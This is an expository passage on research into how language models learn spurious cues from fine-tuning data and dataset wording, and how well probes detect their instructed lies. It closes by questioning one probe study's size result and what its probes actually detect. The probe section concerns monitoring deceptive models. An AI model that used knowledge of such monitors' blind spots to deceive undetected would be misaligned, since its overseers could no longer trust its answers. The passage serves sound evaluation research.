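Larger language models also learn spurious correlations from fine-tuning data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. In those examples, questions in Malay or Indonesian tended to have short answers, and the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to precede code with no introduction. They tested reliance directly by adding such a feature to new prompts and measuring how much the responses changed. All three models clearly showed the learned behaviour, the smallest most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

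Murray and colleagues also give an unusually clear example of a model answering wrongly despite having the relevant information. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The reply itself contains the correct sum, so no probe is needed to find it.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones on MultiNLI with the nouns removed, which should make many of the questions unanswerable. Every model that answered directly, large or small, kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task. The large models also kept more of their performance on new questions in the style of MultiNLI than on new questions without its cues. They could not have memorised either set of new questions, so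 the result suggests that they rely on cues in the wording.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) seemed at first to show that probes work less well on larger models. Kumar fitted probes to Gemma 3 models instructed to answer either honestly or falsely, then tested the probes on answers in eight other styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm. The average score, on the same scale as above, was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar then added four of the styles to the probe's training data and tested it on the other four.

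| Average over the four styles left out of training | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the apparent harm from size was entirely due to narrow training data, but the second experiment also read the largest model at layer 34 instead of layer 27. With plain training data, the model's score rose from 0.485 in the first experiment to 0.921 in the second, and adding the styles raised it by only another 0.062. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, so a claim about how size affects decodability needs a comparison across layers.

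These probes may have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than the deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may have been correct, because the model did not follow that instruction, and the probes scored almost the same on those answers as on confirmed lies.
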